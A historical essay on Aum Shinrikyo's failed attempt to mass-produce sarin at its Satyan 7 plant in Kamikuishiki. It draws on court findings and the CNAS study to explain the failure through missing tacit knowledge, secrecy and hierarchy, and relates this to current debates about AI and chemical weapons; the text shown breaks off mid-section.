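# Aum Shinrikyo's failed sarin plant at Kamikuishiki, 1993–1995, and what it says about AI and chemical weapons

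## The cult and its decision to build a sarin plant

Satyan 7 was a building in Kamikuishiki, a Japanese village near Mount Fuji, where the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to manufacture the nerve agent sarin between 1993 and 1995. The cult numbered its main buildings and took the word "Satyan" from the Sanskrit for truth. Some English sources write "Satyam No. 7". Sarin is a colourless, odourless liquid that evaporates easily and can kill by paralysing the breathing muscles. It descends from a chemical that German researchers found by accident in the 1930s while developing insecticides, and the Chemical Weapons Convention now bans it as a weapon.

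The plant never produced sarin at scale. The sarin Aum used came from laboratories, in far smaller amounts, and two attacks caused all the deaths from it. On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin in Matsumoto, targeting judges they expected to rule against the cult, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, they released it on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. The ministry's *オウム真理教とは* records a fourteenth victim, who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. Earlier sarin attempts against the head of a rival religious group in late 1993 and a lawyer in May 1994 killed nobody.

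Much of what outsiders know about the plant comes from *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank (hereafter "the CNAS study"). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his six co-authors interviewed and wrote to former members of the cult, several of them on death row. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities allowed no recordings. Some of the most important people refused to talk. Danzig and his co-authors acknowledge these limits, and much of the account below relies on the memories of men who had reasons to slant it.

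Researchers still study Aum's sarin plant, which failed thirty years ago, because there are so few other cases. Hummel (2026) reports in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality since the attacks of September 2001. Aum had money, trained scientists, its own buildings and several years to work in, and no other terrorist group is known to have gone so far with chemical weapons. The debate about AI has renewed interest in the case. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) report in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that press coverage this year has revived the argument over whether AI can help people without laboratory experience to misuse biology. Judging such arguments requires some idea of what stops people now, and Aum is one of very few groups known to have run into the obstacles.

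### From yoga school to murder

The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, was born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955 to a poor family in southern Japan. He was blind in one eye and had very little sight in the other. He attended a school for the blind, worked as an acupuncturist, and moved to Tokyo in 1977 hoping to enter university, but failed the entrance exam. In February 1984 he opened a yoga school in a small studio, with fifteen followers according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The next year, a magazine photograph that seemed to show him levitating cross-legged attracted many more.

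From 1986 the most committed followers could become renunciants, which meant cutting off family and friends and handing over everything they owned. Danzig and colleagues count three renunciants at the end of 1986 and 390 at the end of 1989, by which time the cult, now called Aum Shinrikyo, had about 4,000 members in all. As the cult grew, Asahara's preaching became darker, a change Bleek traces in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara first taught that he and his followers would avert the end of the world, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

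Aum's violence began with the cover-up of a follower's death. The follower drowned during religious training in September 1988. Aum wanted legal recognition as a religious corporation, which carried tax advantages and some protection from the state, and a death would have looked bad, so senior members burned the body and scattered the ashes. A friend of the dead man had seen it happen, and when he decided to leave the cult in February 1989, Asahara had him strangled. In April Asahara preached a sermon on *poa*, his term for the idea that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, for the victim's own benefit in the next life. Tokyo's government granted the recognition in August, after the cult had campaigned with protests and legal threats.

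That autumn Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families whose sons and daughters had joined Aum, began to expose its frauds. In the early hours of 4 November 1989, several of Asahara's senior followers broke into Sakamoto's home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. They left an Aum badge behind, but the police did not solve the case until after the subway attack more than five years later.

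In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for Japan's parliament, some campaigning in costume, and all of them lost. Asahara won 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million, and the campaign cost the cult about $7 million. He told his followers that a conspiracy had stolen the election. In April he told the cult's leaders that Aum would now follow "Vajrayana", his term for the part of his teaching that permitted killing.

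Japan's Ministry of Justice and Bleek both treat this defeat as the turning point. Danzig and colleagues add that Asahara had decided in advance to read a defeat as a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction. The defeat seems to have changed the cult's choice of victims more than its readiness to kill, since it had already murdered four people. Asahara had ordered the deaths of people who threatened the cult before the vote, but afterwards he held that the public at large was not worth saving. Within months his followers were trying to poison Tokyo.

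### The people who ran it

Asahara made the decisions, often on a whim. One of his closest followers told the CNAS interviewers that there was no logical explanation for the cult's return to weapons work in late 1992 after a lull, and that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Asahara and his scientists all liked science fiction. At a meeting in early 1993, he told them to read more of it and turn what they found into weapons. Their proposals ranged from guns and missiles to plasma rays.

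Hideo Murai, who led the plant project, studied physics at Osaka University, where he worked on X-rays from celestial bodies. He then spent some years in research at Kobe Steel before joining the cult in 1987. He became head of its "Ministry of Science and Technology", one of a full set of ministries Aum created in 1994. A man stabbed him to death in front of reporters in April 1995, so he never gave his own account of the project.

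The chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba. He became a renunciant in September 1991 after escaping from his parents, who had shut him in the house to keep him away from Aum. From late 1992 he had his own small laboratory at Kamikuishiki. He was easily the cult's most able scientist, but he ranked below several of the people assigned to help him and said he could not refuse them.

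Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor who gave up his hospital training in August 1989 to become Asahara's personal physician. Nine weeks later he and Murai took part in the Sakamoto murders. He assisted in both the biological and the chemical work. The CNAS study got more information from him than from any other informant, so its account of the plant depends to a fair extent on his.

Kiyohide Hayakawa, another of the Sakamoto killers, was older than the rest and had more business experience. He held a graduate degree in landscape planning and had worked for a large construction company on golf courses and housing estates. In Aum he bought land and supplies and ran the "Ministry of Construction". None of these careers, as Danzig and colleagues describe them, included running a chemical factory.

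### Money, recruits and companies

Few violent groups could have seriously considered building such a plant. Aum could, partly because of the money and property its members gave it. Renunciants signed over their property, and new recruits paid thousands of dollars for rituals such as drinking a little of Asahara's blood. The cult also ran businesses. The Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教* lists 20 of them, including computer shops and restaurants, as an important source of funds. The cult's spending may be the best measure of its income. A United Nations estimate cited in the CNAS study put the cost of Satyan 7 and its contents at $30 million, more than four times the cost of the election campaign that had strained the cult's finances in 1990.

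The cult also had about 11,400 members by March 1995, including some 1,400 renunciants who lived in its compounds and did as they were told. (The cult itself claimed 40,000 members worldwide, a figure repeated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.) Asahara had spoken at university festivals and argued that his doctrine agreed with science, which appealed especially to science and engineering students. Many of the men around him thought experiments could prove that spiritual experiences were real, and they had built a headset that was supposed to feed Asahara's brainwaves to his disciples.

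Aum bought what it needed through front companies. Hayakawa had used one in 1990 to buy land in the village of Namino, where the neighbours would not knowingly have sold to Aum. For the sarin project, the cult already controlled a nominal chemical firm and set up two more companies under it, so that its orders for industrial goods appeared to come from ordinary businesses.

### The turn to chemistry

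Aum's first attempts at mass killing used biological weapons. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, ran the programme. In 1990 and 1993, the cult sprayed Tokyo and its surroundings with large quantities of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax. Neighbours complained about the smell, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody fell ill. Genetic tests years later matched the anthrax to a harmless strain of the kind that vets use to vaccinate cattle.

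As Bleek says, the cult's chemical weapons work ran alongside its biological work and ended up as a substitute for it, although short accounts, including the Council on Foreign Relations profile, say that the cult moved to chemical weapons after this failure. Murai was already bringing in equipment for chemical weapons at Namino in the summer of 1990. The cult stripped the site only because police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders that October over the land purchase. Nakagawa dates the change of priority to August 1993. By then Asahara suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

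Accounts differ on how the cult came to make sarin. Tsuchiya told the CNAS interviewers that Murai returned from Russia in June 1993, said that enemies might attack the cult with chemical weapons, and asked him to work out how to detect them. By his account, the first sarin he made, a small sample that summer, was for defence. The Ministry of Justice's *地下鉄サリン事件* states that Asahara ordered his senior followers in 1993 to research and develop sarin because it was so lethal, and does not mention a defensive purpose. The two accounts could both be true if Murai misled Tsuchiya, but Tsuchiya was condemned to death for the attacks and so had a reason to remember his early work as defensive.

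Murai next told Tsuchiya to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, which left little room for misunderstanding, whatever Tsuchiya had believed in June. Tsuchiya says he was reluctant. The figure seems to have come from Asahara. Japan's Ministry of Justice quotes him as saying that the only option was to spread 70 tonnes of sarin over Tokyo, and the cult bought a Russian military helicopter to do it.

Engineers use the term scale-up for going from a laboratory sample to tonnes in a plant, which is a different job from making the sample. Suppose a cook who makes good tomato soup at home opens a factory to fill ten thousand tins a day. The recipe is the same, but the pan is now a vat, the tomatoes come by the lorryload, and thirty people on shifts have to do what she used to do alone, with the same result every time. Some of what she knows is explicit knowledge, which she can write down, such as the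 ingredients, the amounts and the order of steps. Her sense of when the soup looks right is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing a thing or working next to someone who can do it, and that they struggle to put into words. Running the factory also takes tacit knowledge, most of it different from what she learned in her kitchen.

Danzig and colleagues use this distinction to explain why Aum got further with chemistry than with biology. Tsuchiya learned what he needed for the laboratory largely by reading. Endo also read, but growing and keeping microbes takes practice, and he had trained on viruses while his programme used bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig at the launch of the study's first edition as saying "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately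 trained, you follow the recipe". Tsuchiya was also a much better scientist than Endo, so this single case cannot show how much of the difference was due to the field and how much to the scientist.

In the summer of 1993, Tsuchiya showed that he could make a small amount of sarin at a laboratory bench. Based on that result, Murai began to design a factory.

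## Construction, breakdowns and the July 1994 leak

The cult began work on the plant around November 1993. Satyan 7 stood in Fujigane, a district at the southern tip of Kamikuishiki that settlers had cleared for farming after the war. Aum had been building there since 1990 and eventually put up more than ten large buildings, some directly across the road from farmhouses. In *Japan's celebrity psychopath*, Hills describes white steel hangars three storeys tall, many of them windowless, amid dairy pasture. A dormitory for ordinary members and a prefabricated hut stood right beside Satyan 7. A paper from Japan's Cabinet Office identifies the hut, in an aerial photograph, as where the cult's chemists actually made sarin.

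Asahara's target of 70 tonnes was a total with no timetable. Some later accounts put the plant's capacity at thousands of kilograms a year, and at that rate 70 tonnes would have taken many years. The estimated cost of $30 million is small beside the $1 billion in assets that US congressional staff attributed to the cult in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). One cult leader claimed about $1.5 billion. Both asset figures deserve some caution, given how far the 1990 election campaign had strained the cult's finances.

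Murai's team had already started two chemical plants in 1990 as part of a plan for a different chemical weapon, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment on Asahara, which the Courts of Japan publish. The team finished neither, and the plan petered out by August 1991. It then worked on an airship, a hovercraft and a robot for handing out leaflets, which the judges accepted had at least looked like the real things. Asahara wanted them as advertisements to persuade science graduates that Aum had advanced technology.

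Asahara also divided the group's attention between the sarin plant and his other ideas. In February 1993 he sent Murai to Russia to collect information on guns and rockets, and in September he took Murai to Australia to look for uranium. From June 1994, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, followers at Kamikuishiki were making parts for a planned 1,000 automatic rifles.

Renunciants supplied the labour, working unpaid and at all hours. Nonaka, a lecturer at a women's university in Osaka, studied the cult's neighbours in *不気味さの論理* ("The logic of eeriness"). Residents described followers who slept two or three hours a night and kept crashing their cars, at least once fatally. People that tired should not have been working in a chemical plant, and most of those at Satyan 7 were also young and had little experience of such work. Equipment leaked and broke down, and some workers were injured.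 Asahara and Murai, neither of whom had ever run a factory, pressed them to hurry.

### The night of 9 July 1994

By the summer of 1994, the people of Fujigane had been complaining about Aum for four years. One farmer, who lived opposite another of the cult's buildings, told the researchers about rock-breaking machines that ran until two or three in the morning. When somebody called the police, the noise stopped for half an hour, then resumed. Smoke from burning rubbish filled his cowshed, and the cult told him it was fog. Guards with wooden swords followed people who came to pick wild plants.

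The rest of the village gave Fujigane little help. Fujigane lay across a mountain pass, and for years its settlers could reach the village office by road only through neighbouring towns. In 1991 the village stopped refusing to register Aum members as residents, and the protest movement split. Nonaka points out how odd it was that Fujigane, which had solid grievances, fought the cult more or less alone, when the whole village and the prefecture had backed the campaign in Namino, where the cult did no tangible harm. To outsiders, Fujigane's complaints sounded like an ordinary quarrel with a bad neighbour.

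In early July, a resident noticed that the leaves of the beeches and ginkgos around Satyan 7 were changing colour, and reported it to the village office, the police and the local health centre. In the middle of the night of 9 July, the household almost directly opposite Satyan 7 noticed a foul smell and had trouble breathing. They fled uphill to the house of the neighbour who had reported the leaves.

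That neighbour went down to look, found it harder to breathe with every step, turned back and called the police emergency number. Cult members were driving people to other buildings. The neighbour opened a car door and asked what had happened, but nobody inside answered. Between 10 and 16 members in gas masks were sitting outside Satyan 7 and seemed dazed.

Police and health officials came the next day, but the neighbour said they had come about the leaves, not the smell. Cult members told them that they had noticed no odour, that the residents' own smells sometimes bothered the cult, and that they would hardly do something so harmful to themselves. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the cult refused to let the police into the compound and that the police did not pursue the matter. Around this time officials found industrial chemicals in the area, and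 the health centre told the cult to look after them properly. The neighbour later regretted that nobody had kept samples of the leaves or the soil.

The neighbour was recalling these events some years later and is a little vague about the order of the official visits. But the main points fit the village's chronology and the American inquiry, which both give the same date and mention a strong smell near the cult's buildings. Nonaka notes that the smell later turned out to come from a by-product of making sarin.

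### Why nobody searched the building

The leak came twelve days after the attack in Matsumoto, and less than a week after the authorities announced that the poison used there was sarin. People in Fujigane connected the two events. They had noticed newspaper reports of the Matsumoto case pinned up at Satyan 7 and at none of the other buildings. One resident asked a cult member outright whether Aum had done it, and the member replied that the cult's Matsumoto branch was a long way from the scene.

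Police in Nagano prefecture, where Matsumoto is, suspected Yoshiyuki Kono rather than Aum. Kono, a company employee, had first reported the gas and kept various chemicals at home. An instructor at the army's chemical school, who later wrote the Cabinet Office paper, recalls that police showed a colleague the list of what they had seized and asked whether it could make sarin. The colleague saw at a glance that it could not, but the police asked whether there wasn't some way to do it. The instructor told his students that Kono was almost certainly innocent, because whoever made the sarin must have had university training in chemistry and a properly equipped laboratory. Aum fitted that description well, but the officers who went to Fujigane about the leaves were dealing with a sect that had been annoying its neighbours since 1990.

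A search could have found plenty of evidence of crime. On 10 July, the day after the leak, cult members in one of the Kamikuishiki buildings tortured and strangled a follower whom Asahara suspected of spying. A court later convicted Asahara of this murder, among others.

Senate staff were told that after the leak, cult members quickly took apart the truck they had used in Matsumoto, for fear that the police would come back and find it. The staff surmised that this might partly explain why the subway attackers had to rely on a much cruder method eight months later. If so, the leak indirectly saved lives in Tokyo.

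### The earlier smell in Tokyo

The July 1994 complaints are easy to confuse with an outbreak of complaints that Aum had caused a year earlier. On 29 June 1993, five residents of Kameido, in the east of Tokyo, reported a foul smell to the local environmental health office. Officials traced it to the cult's eight-storey building there, but the cult refused to let them in. The office received 118 complaints on 1 July alone, some from people who had lost their appetite or felt sick. The next day, Asahara agreed to stop whatever he was doing and move out. When officials inspected the building on 16 July, they found stained walls and no equipment.

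The smell came from the cult's failed anthrax attacks, launched from the roof, and not from sarin. The judgment published by the Courts of Japan records two releases from the building, the second directed by Asahara at the scene, and finds that they caused only a commotion over the smell. Work on the sarin plant began about four months later. The year and place therefore matter in any short account that mentions Aum, an odour, July and officials being turned away, because only the Kamikuishiki smell has any bearing on Satyan 7.

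### The soil sample

The residents' complaints had not turned the Matsumoto investigation towards Aum, but the Kamikuishiki leak eventually did, according to the Cabinet Office paper. Nagano's police had also been tracing sales of the materials needed for sarin. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, reports that within a month of the Matsumoto attack they had traced the purchases to one of the cult's front companies.

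In early October 1994 a Nagano detective, dressed as a hiker picking wild vegetables, collected soil near the cult's buildings, beside a stream that ran past Satyan 7. In mid-November the national police laboratory reported that the soil contained a by-product of making sarin. Newspapers later called this "sarin residue", which is roughly right. The by-product was strong evidence that somebody nearby had made sarin, but it could not show which building it came from, because the laboratory hut was next door to the plant.

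After a helicopter crew flying over the village spotted the cult's Russian military helicopter, the army's intelligence staff also began quietly collecting information. Their photographs showed equipment on Satyan 7 of a kind found at large chemical plants.

The police still did not go in. According to the Cabinet Office paper, by the end of the year they had six cases that could have justified searching some of the cult's sites, but they doubted that they had legal grounds to search all of them at once. The paper also suggests that Aum's status as a religious corporation made investigators hesitate. David Kaplan, a journalist who co-wrote a book on the cult, told Schreiber that the official response was "disgraceful" and that the authorities "failed at almost every turn".

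Kaplan's verdict seems fair to the police who had ignored years of complaints about fraud and kidnapping. It is less fair to the Nagano force, which first suspected the wrong man but had the purchase records within weeks and the soil within about three months of the leak. The four months between the laboratory's report and the first raid on Kamikuishiki are the hardest to defend.

### The shrine

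On 1 January 1995 the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers, ran a front-page story by its police reporter Akihiko Misawa, reporting that investigators had found sarin residue in the soil outside Satyan 7. Some police officers wanted to raid the cult immediately and others wanted more evidence first, but the cult acted before the police raided it.

Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, later said he had expected the press to find out eventually, but not so soon. Asahara ordered him to get rid of everything connected with sarin. The cult then had about 20 litres of it in storage, well under a thousandth of the amount Asahara wanted. By Nakagawa's account, he went without sleep for the first three days and the job took until the end of February. He failed to destroy all the ingredients, and the cult used what was left to make the sarin for the subway attack.

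Satyan 7 itself was too big to dispose of, so followers stopped work on the plant and disguised the building as a place of worship, hiding the machinery behind a large statue of the Hindu god Shiva, the cult's chief deity. Photographs in the Cabinet Office paper show the statue in place and the plant behind it after the statue's removal.

Accounts differ on when the plant stopped. According to some English-language accounts, it stood idle after the accident in the summer of 1994. According to the ministry's summary of the court's findings, the cult worked on it until late December, which fits a halt on New Year's Day. The evidence for the later date is better, though there may well have been long stoppages between the summer and December.

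The World Religions and Spirituality Project records that Aum publicly denied everything. Asahara had been telling followers since at least April 1994 that aircraft were spraying him with poison gas. A rumour also circulated in the press that the villagers of Kamikuishiki, tired of the cult, had made the sarin themselves to frame it. By this time, residents had found listening devices in three places connected with their committee against Aum, apparently planted by the cult.

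### The raids and the verdicts

The police finally decided on a large operation after cult members abducted a notary's official in Tokyo at the end of February 1995, hoping to find his sister, who had fled Aum. He died in captivity. Forces from several prefectures met secretly and agreed to search the cult's sites at the same time. On 19 March, at an army base near Tokyo, instructors from the chemical school gave 400 riot police half a day's training in protective suits and masks. The instructors whispered among themselves that a raid over sarin must be coming.

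Asahara also knew about it. The judges found that on 18 March he and his closest followers planned the subway attack in the back of a limousine, expecting it to disrupt the raids, according to WorldWide Religious News' *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. The attack, on 20 March, delayed the police very little, if at all.

On 22 March officers entered Kamikuishiki, officially to investigate the kidnapping. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tokyo Gas Attack* describes a filthy compound littered with industrial equipment and chemical tanks. About 50 followers appeared comatose, and doctors found them malnourished and dehydrated. One woman said the cult had kept her in a crate. Two days later Asahara said in a statement that the chemicals were for legitimate manufacturing, but the chemists the Senate staff consulted did not believe him.

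By early September the police had carried out more than 500 raids at about 300 places, seized 66,000 items and arrested 398 followers, some for traffic offences. The last members left Kamikuishiki in November 1996, and the next month the cult's bankruptcy trustee handed its land in Fujigane to the village. One of the plant's neighbours told the researchers it was lucky that Aum had destroyed itself, and wondered what would have happened with cleverer opponents.

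The Japan Times' *Aum chemist sentenced to hang* reports that the Tokyo District Court sentenced Tsuchiya to death on 30 January 2004 for helping to make the sarin used in both attacks. He was the eleventh member of the cult to receive a death sentence. Asahara received the same sentence on 27 February and was hanged in July 2018.

Prosecutors had shortened the list of charges to speed up Asahara's trial, but they kept the plant as one of the 13 cases against him. They did not have to show that it had killed anybody, because preparing for murder is itself a crime in Japan. The court found that Asahara had intended to murder people indiscriminately by spraying sarin, and that he had brought the plant in Satyan 7 close to completion between November 1993 and late December 1994. It also found that his followers had loaded the raw materials and operated the plant to make sarin.

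## How investigators explained the failure

Early American writers on the case treated the machinery behind the Shiva statue as a weapons factory that had worked, or could have. Kyle Olson, a consultant on chemical and biological weapons, thought the plant crude by industry standards but capable of making the sarin used in Matsumoto. He wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (1999) that the cult designed it to make thousands of kilograms a year. Readers could easily take him to mean that the Matsumoto sarin came from the plant, though he never quite wrote that. The Cabinet Office paper places the cult's sarin-making in the hut next door.

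Olson told the US Senate in 1995 that Aum had made numerous mistakes and was not very competent, Reader (2012) recalls in *Globally Aum*. This alarmed Olson because if such an unsophisticated group could secretly make chemical weapons, so could others. Many people in Washington agreed. Reader writes that the US government spent billions of dollars between 1998 and 2001 preparing for such attacks. Sceptics such as David Rapoport, who thought much of the money was wasted, had little influence.

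In *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), Jonathan Tucker, a former UN arms inspector, credited the cult with the "technical expertise needed to manufacture and deliver a deadly chemical warfare agent". Just before, he wrote that the subway attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if not for the poor quality of the sarin and the crude way the cult released it. The two statements are consistent only if he meant fairly modest expertise.

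One early writer, Jean Pascal Zanders, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, did ask what had gone wrong. He complained that analysts did not examine how groups made chemical and biological weapons, and more or less assumed that any group that wanted them would get them. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999), he borrowed a model from the study of state weapons programmes. A group starts with an idea of a weapon and then meets a series of thresholds, such as a shortage of money, materials or skills. Crossing each one takes resources, and the group may compromise on the weapon to get across. The result can be far from the original idea, and if the thresholds take too many resources in total, the group ends up with no weapon.

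Zanders thought Aum's educated recruits were skilled enough to set up the programmes and build the installations, but that the cult then relied on relatively unskilled members to operate and maintain them, which contributed to accidents and leaks. He also blamed secrecy inside the cult, its habit of choosing people for their devotion, and its lack of specialists, since the people who developed the weapons also designed the sprayers and carried out the attacks. Most of his account, written more than a decade before the CNAS study, has held up well.

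### The prison interviews

Danzig began visiting the Tokyo Detention House in 2008, and a larger team went back in 2010. Thirteen years of trials had left questions unanswered. Danzig and colleagues explain that the Japanese police had concentrated on collecting evidence for the sarin prosecutions and had not tried to understand Aum as an organisation. The defendants had not told the courts everything either.

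The first interviews lasted half an hour. Only two members of the team spoke Japanese, and the conversations switched between two languages and were full of scientific terms. Endo, who had run the biological programme, showed no willingness to talk, and the rules for condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway. Murai, who had run the chemical programme, was dead. The researchers therefore relied on subordinates' memories of events from about fifteen years earlier.

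The condemned men had an obvious reason to say they had only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues considered this but mostly believed them, because the interviews took place long after the verdicts, the men often admitted their own guilt, and what they said about orders matched more objective reports. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the men were honest, but weaker grounds for trusting their memory of technical details, such as what a piece of equipment produced.

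The researchers also hoped to help governments prepare without helping terrorists. After consulting several advisers, they obscured some details, including in diagrams, and held back their description of how Aum made sarin. As a result, readers have to take some of the technical argument on trust.

### What changed in the second edition

When CNAS (2011) released the first edition that July, it promised "never-before documented information" about the cult. The first edition reported, incorrectly, that Aum's mass-production methods had yielded a small amount of sarin. By December 2012, after further interviews with Nakagawa and Tsuchiya, Danzig and colleagues had concluded that the cult made substantial amounts in the laboratory but never reached factory production in Satyan 7.

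The correction involves only a little sarin, but it matters greatly to the history of the plant. According to the second edition, Aum never managed to move from laboratory to factory production. The first edition's account would have meant that Aum had made that move, however badly, and needed only to improve.

According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the court found that followers operated the plant to make sarin. That finding does not settle whether the plant produced any, which the judges did not have to decide. So the second edition does not contradict the verdict, and it rests on more interviews than the first.

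The reference site Encyclopedia.com still reprints Olson's article, which gives the older account, and readers could easily conclude from it that Satyan 7 supplied the sarin for the attacks.

Danzig and colleagues offer a good explanation for such mistakes. They imagine several observers, each aware of only one of Aum's programmes. Someone who had seen only the hunt for uranium would call the cult malicious and bizarre but basically harmless. Someone who had seen only the chemical programme would describe a powerful, skilled organisation capable of industrial-scale production. An observer of the biological programme would reach a judgement between these two. The first American accounts of the plant resemble the second observer's view. The researchers warn that they are prone to the same error, and cite their own change of mind about the plant as an example.

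### Does a recipe work in a factory?

The CNAS study ends with ten findings, presented both as conclusions about Aum and as hypotheses about other groups. The first is that terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people will probably find chemical weapons easier to obtain than biological ones. At the study's launch in July 2011, Danzig said that trained people can follow a recipe in chemistry but need a hands-on feel for biology. CNAS's report on the event adds another reason from the study, which is that the cult could buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market.

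The remark fits what happened in the laboratory, where Tsuchiya succeeded and Endo failed despite having plenty of equipment. By the study's estimate, the cult's tanks could have produced about 450 tonnes of liquid in the attempt to make botulinum toxin. One follower fell into a tank and nearly drowned but showed no sign of illness.

Danzig's remark fits the factory much less well. When he made it, he and his co-authors still believed that the plant had produced a little sarin, a claim the second edition dropped. His condition that the chemist be "appropriately trained" also matters more than it seems to, because Tsuchiya was trained for the laboratory, and a chemical plant requires its own hands-on skill.

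The same caution applies to the study's rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to make a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. "Weeks" is reasonable for a chemist at a bench, but Aum spent about thirteen months on its Satyan 7 factory without producing any sarin there.

Aum's experience is not evidence that scaling up is easier in chemistry than in biology, though it may be. The cult produced large volumes of harmless biological material, but it could not make lethal sarin in volume.

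### Secrecy and rank

Aum could not advertise for people who had built a chemical plant before, as a company could. Borrowing terms from economics, Danzig and colleagues write that the cult had ample demand for weapons and adequate money, information and materials, but a very small supply of suitable people. When a programme needed somebody, the leaders picked whichever trusted believer seemed closest to the job.

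Fear of discovery also led the cult to build things it could have bought or commissioned. The researchers blame this for some of the delays and difficulties in chemical production. The cult probably had other motives too. Asahara seems to have felt that making things in-house was quicker and cheaper, and the cult also did ordinary work itself that it had no need to hide.

Secrecy also made failures harder to understand. After the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. The cult could not easily ask an outsider who was right. The plant must have had a similar problem. After a leak as bad as the one in July 1994, inspectors and outside engineers would have examined an ordinary firm's building thoroughly, but Aum told the officials who came that it had not smelled anything.

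The cult's hierarchy both helped and hindered its weapons work. At the start, Asahara could assign workers and money to a weapons programme by giving an order, and his followers treated his orders as the will of a saviour. Those who disobeyed their superiors risked punishment, including torture. But the people with the power to make decisions were badly placed to make them. Endo owed much of his rank to his religious standing and his success in raising money, and his rank kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya, who understood the chemistry, was a quiet junior whom the leaders regarded as a supplier of technical skills.

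Danzig and colleagues trace accidents and failures directly to this arrangement, in which Asahara demanded attacks at reckless speed and the senior men set production targets far too high. According to CNAS, leaders also often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to win his approval. If that happened with the plant, Asahara may not have known how far it was from working.

In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley turns this sort of observation into a general theory. She argues that the right information and expertise do not guarantee a weapon, because success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its work, how its parts fit together and its social environment. She developed the argument from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, then applied it to the smaller efforts of South Africa and Aum and found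 the same constraints. She thinks secret programmes suffer most, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

The theory answers a question that had bothered people in the field. Adalja (2015) reviewed her later book on the subject in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* and found her account convincing. Adalja admits that audiences often asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if it was so easy, and that the usual answer did not satisfy even the person giving it.

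All of her cases are biological, however, so her argument has to be extended to cover a sarin plant. That seems reasonable, since Zanders found much the same weaknesses in Aum's chemical and biological work, and Danzig and colleagues discuss secrecy and hierarchy for both programmes together. But the three accounts agree partly because they all draw on the same cult, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

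Secrecy does not always stop a weapons programme from finding what it lacks. Iraq, like Aum, hid its chemical weapons programme, but Zanders points out that Western companies supplied it with key technologies for large-scale production. Danzig and colleagues regard cooperation between a government and a terrorist group as a special danger because governments, which also work in secret, have far more people and better access to outside experts.

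### Police pressure and persistence

The study describes the police pursuit of Aum as plainly lax. The researchers found no sign that fear of arrest or punishment ever affected the cult's commitment to these weapons. But that fear did change what the cult did from month to month, leading it to halt its biological attacks, hide the plant and attack the subway before it was ready. At the launch, Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor".

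Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have been deadlier if Aum had not destroyed its purer sarin a few months earlier because it feared discovery. If they are right, even slow and clumsy policing saved lives, although it also hastened the attack.

The researchers were more struck by how little the cult's own failures discouraged it. People fell ill, equipment broke, attacks went wrong, and Asahara dropped whole programmes for months at a time, but the cult always came back to them. In Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, the biological programme gets the same verdict: repeated failures did not dissuade Aum. (Bleek did some of the early research for the CNAS project, so this is not quite a second opinion.)

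One of the study's ten findings is that this persistence led to success. After the correction in the second edition, "success" can only mean laboratory sarin and the attacks made with it. At the plant, persistence had not succeeded before the cult ran out of time. The study still draws a warning from the whole record, comparing the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, where several empty chambers are no reason to expect the next one to be empty.

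### Nakagawa's few years

In interviews for the second edition, Nakagawa said that Aum would have achieved mass production at the plant within a few more years. The authors report this as his view.

There are reasons to take him seriously. He had been close to both programmes, the researchers considered him an unusually open and helpful witness, and he had little to gain by making the cult sound more dangerous than it was. The cult's record of returning to failed projects also supports what he said.

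But Nakagawa was a doctor with no experience of industrial plants, and was hardly better able than Murai to judge how much work remained. His forecast also assumes that for years the money would have lasted, the exhausted workforce would have kept going, Asahara would have stayed interested and the police would not have intervened. By the end of 1994, Nagano's detectives were already investigating the cult. Asahara might also have lost interest, since the cult had worked hard on botulinum toxin in 1990 and then abandoned it for the next two years.

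His estimate also seems to conflict with the court's finding that the plant was close to completion in December 1994. Both could be right if learning to run the plant would have taken much longer than building it. The estimate is decent evidence that Aum was not close to mass production, since even an insider who believed in eventual success thought it was years away. It is rather weak evidence that Aum would ever have succeeded.

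### Was missing know-how the cause?

One explanation is that Aum had the recipe but lacked the tacit knowledge to use it on a large scale, and much of the evidence fits. The same organisation, with the same chemist, succeeded in a laboratory and failed in a plant, so a lack of written chemistry cannot be the whole explanation. Aum's leaders had apparently reached a similar diagnosis, since Olson reports that the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers in the autumn of 1994.

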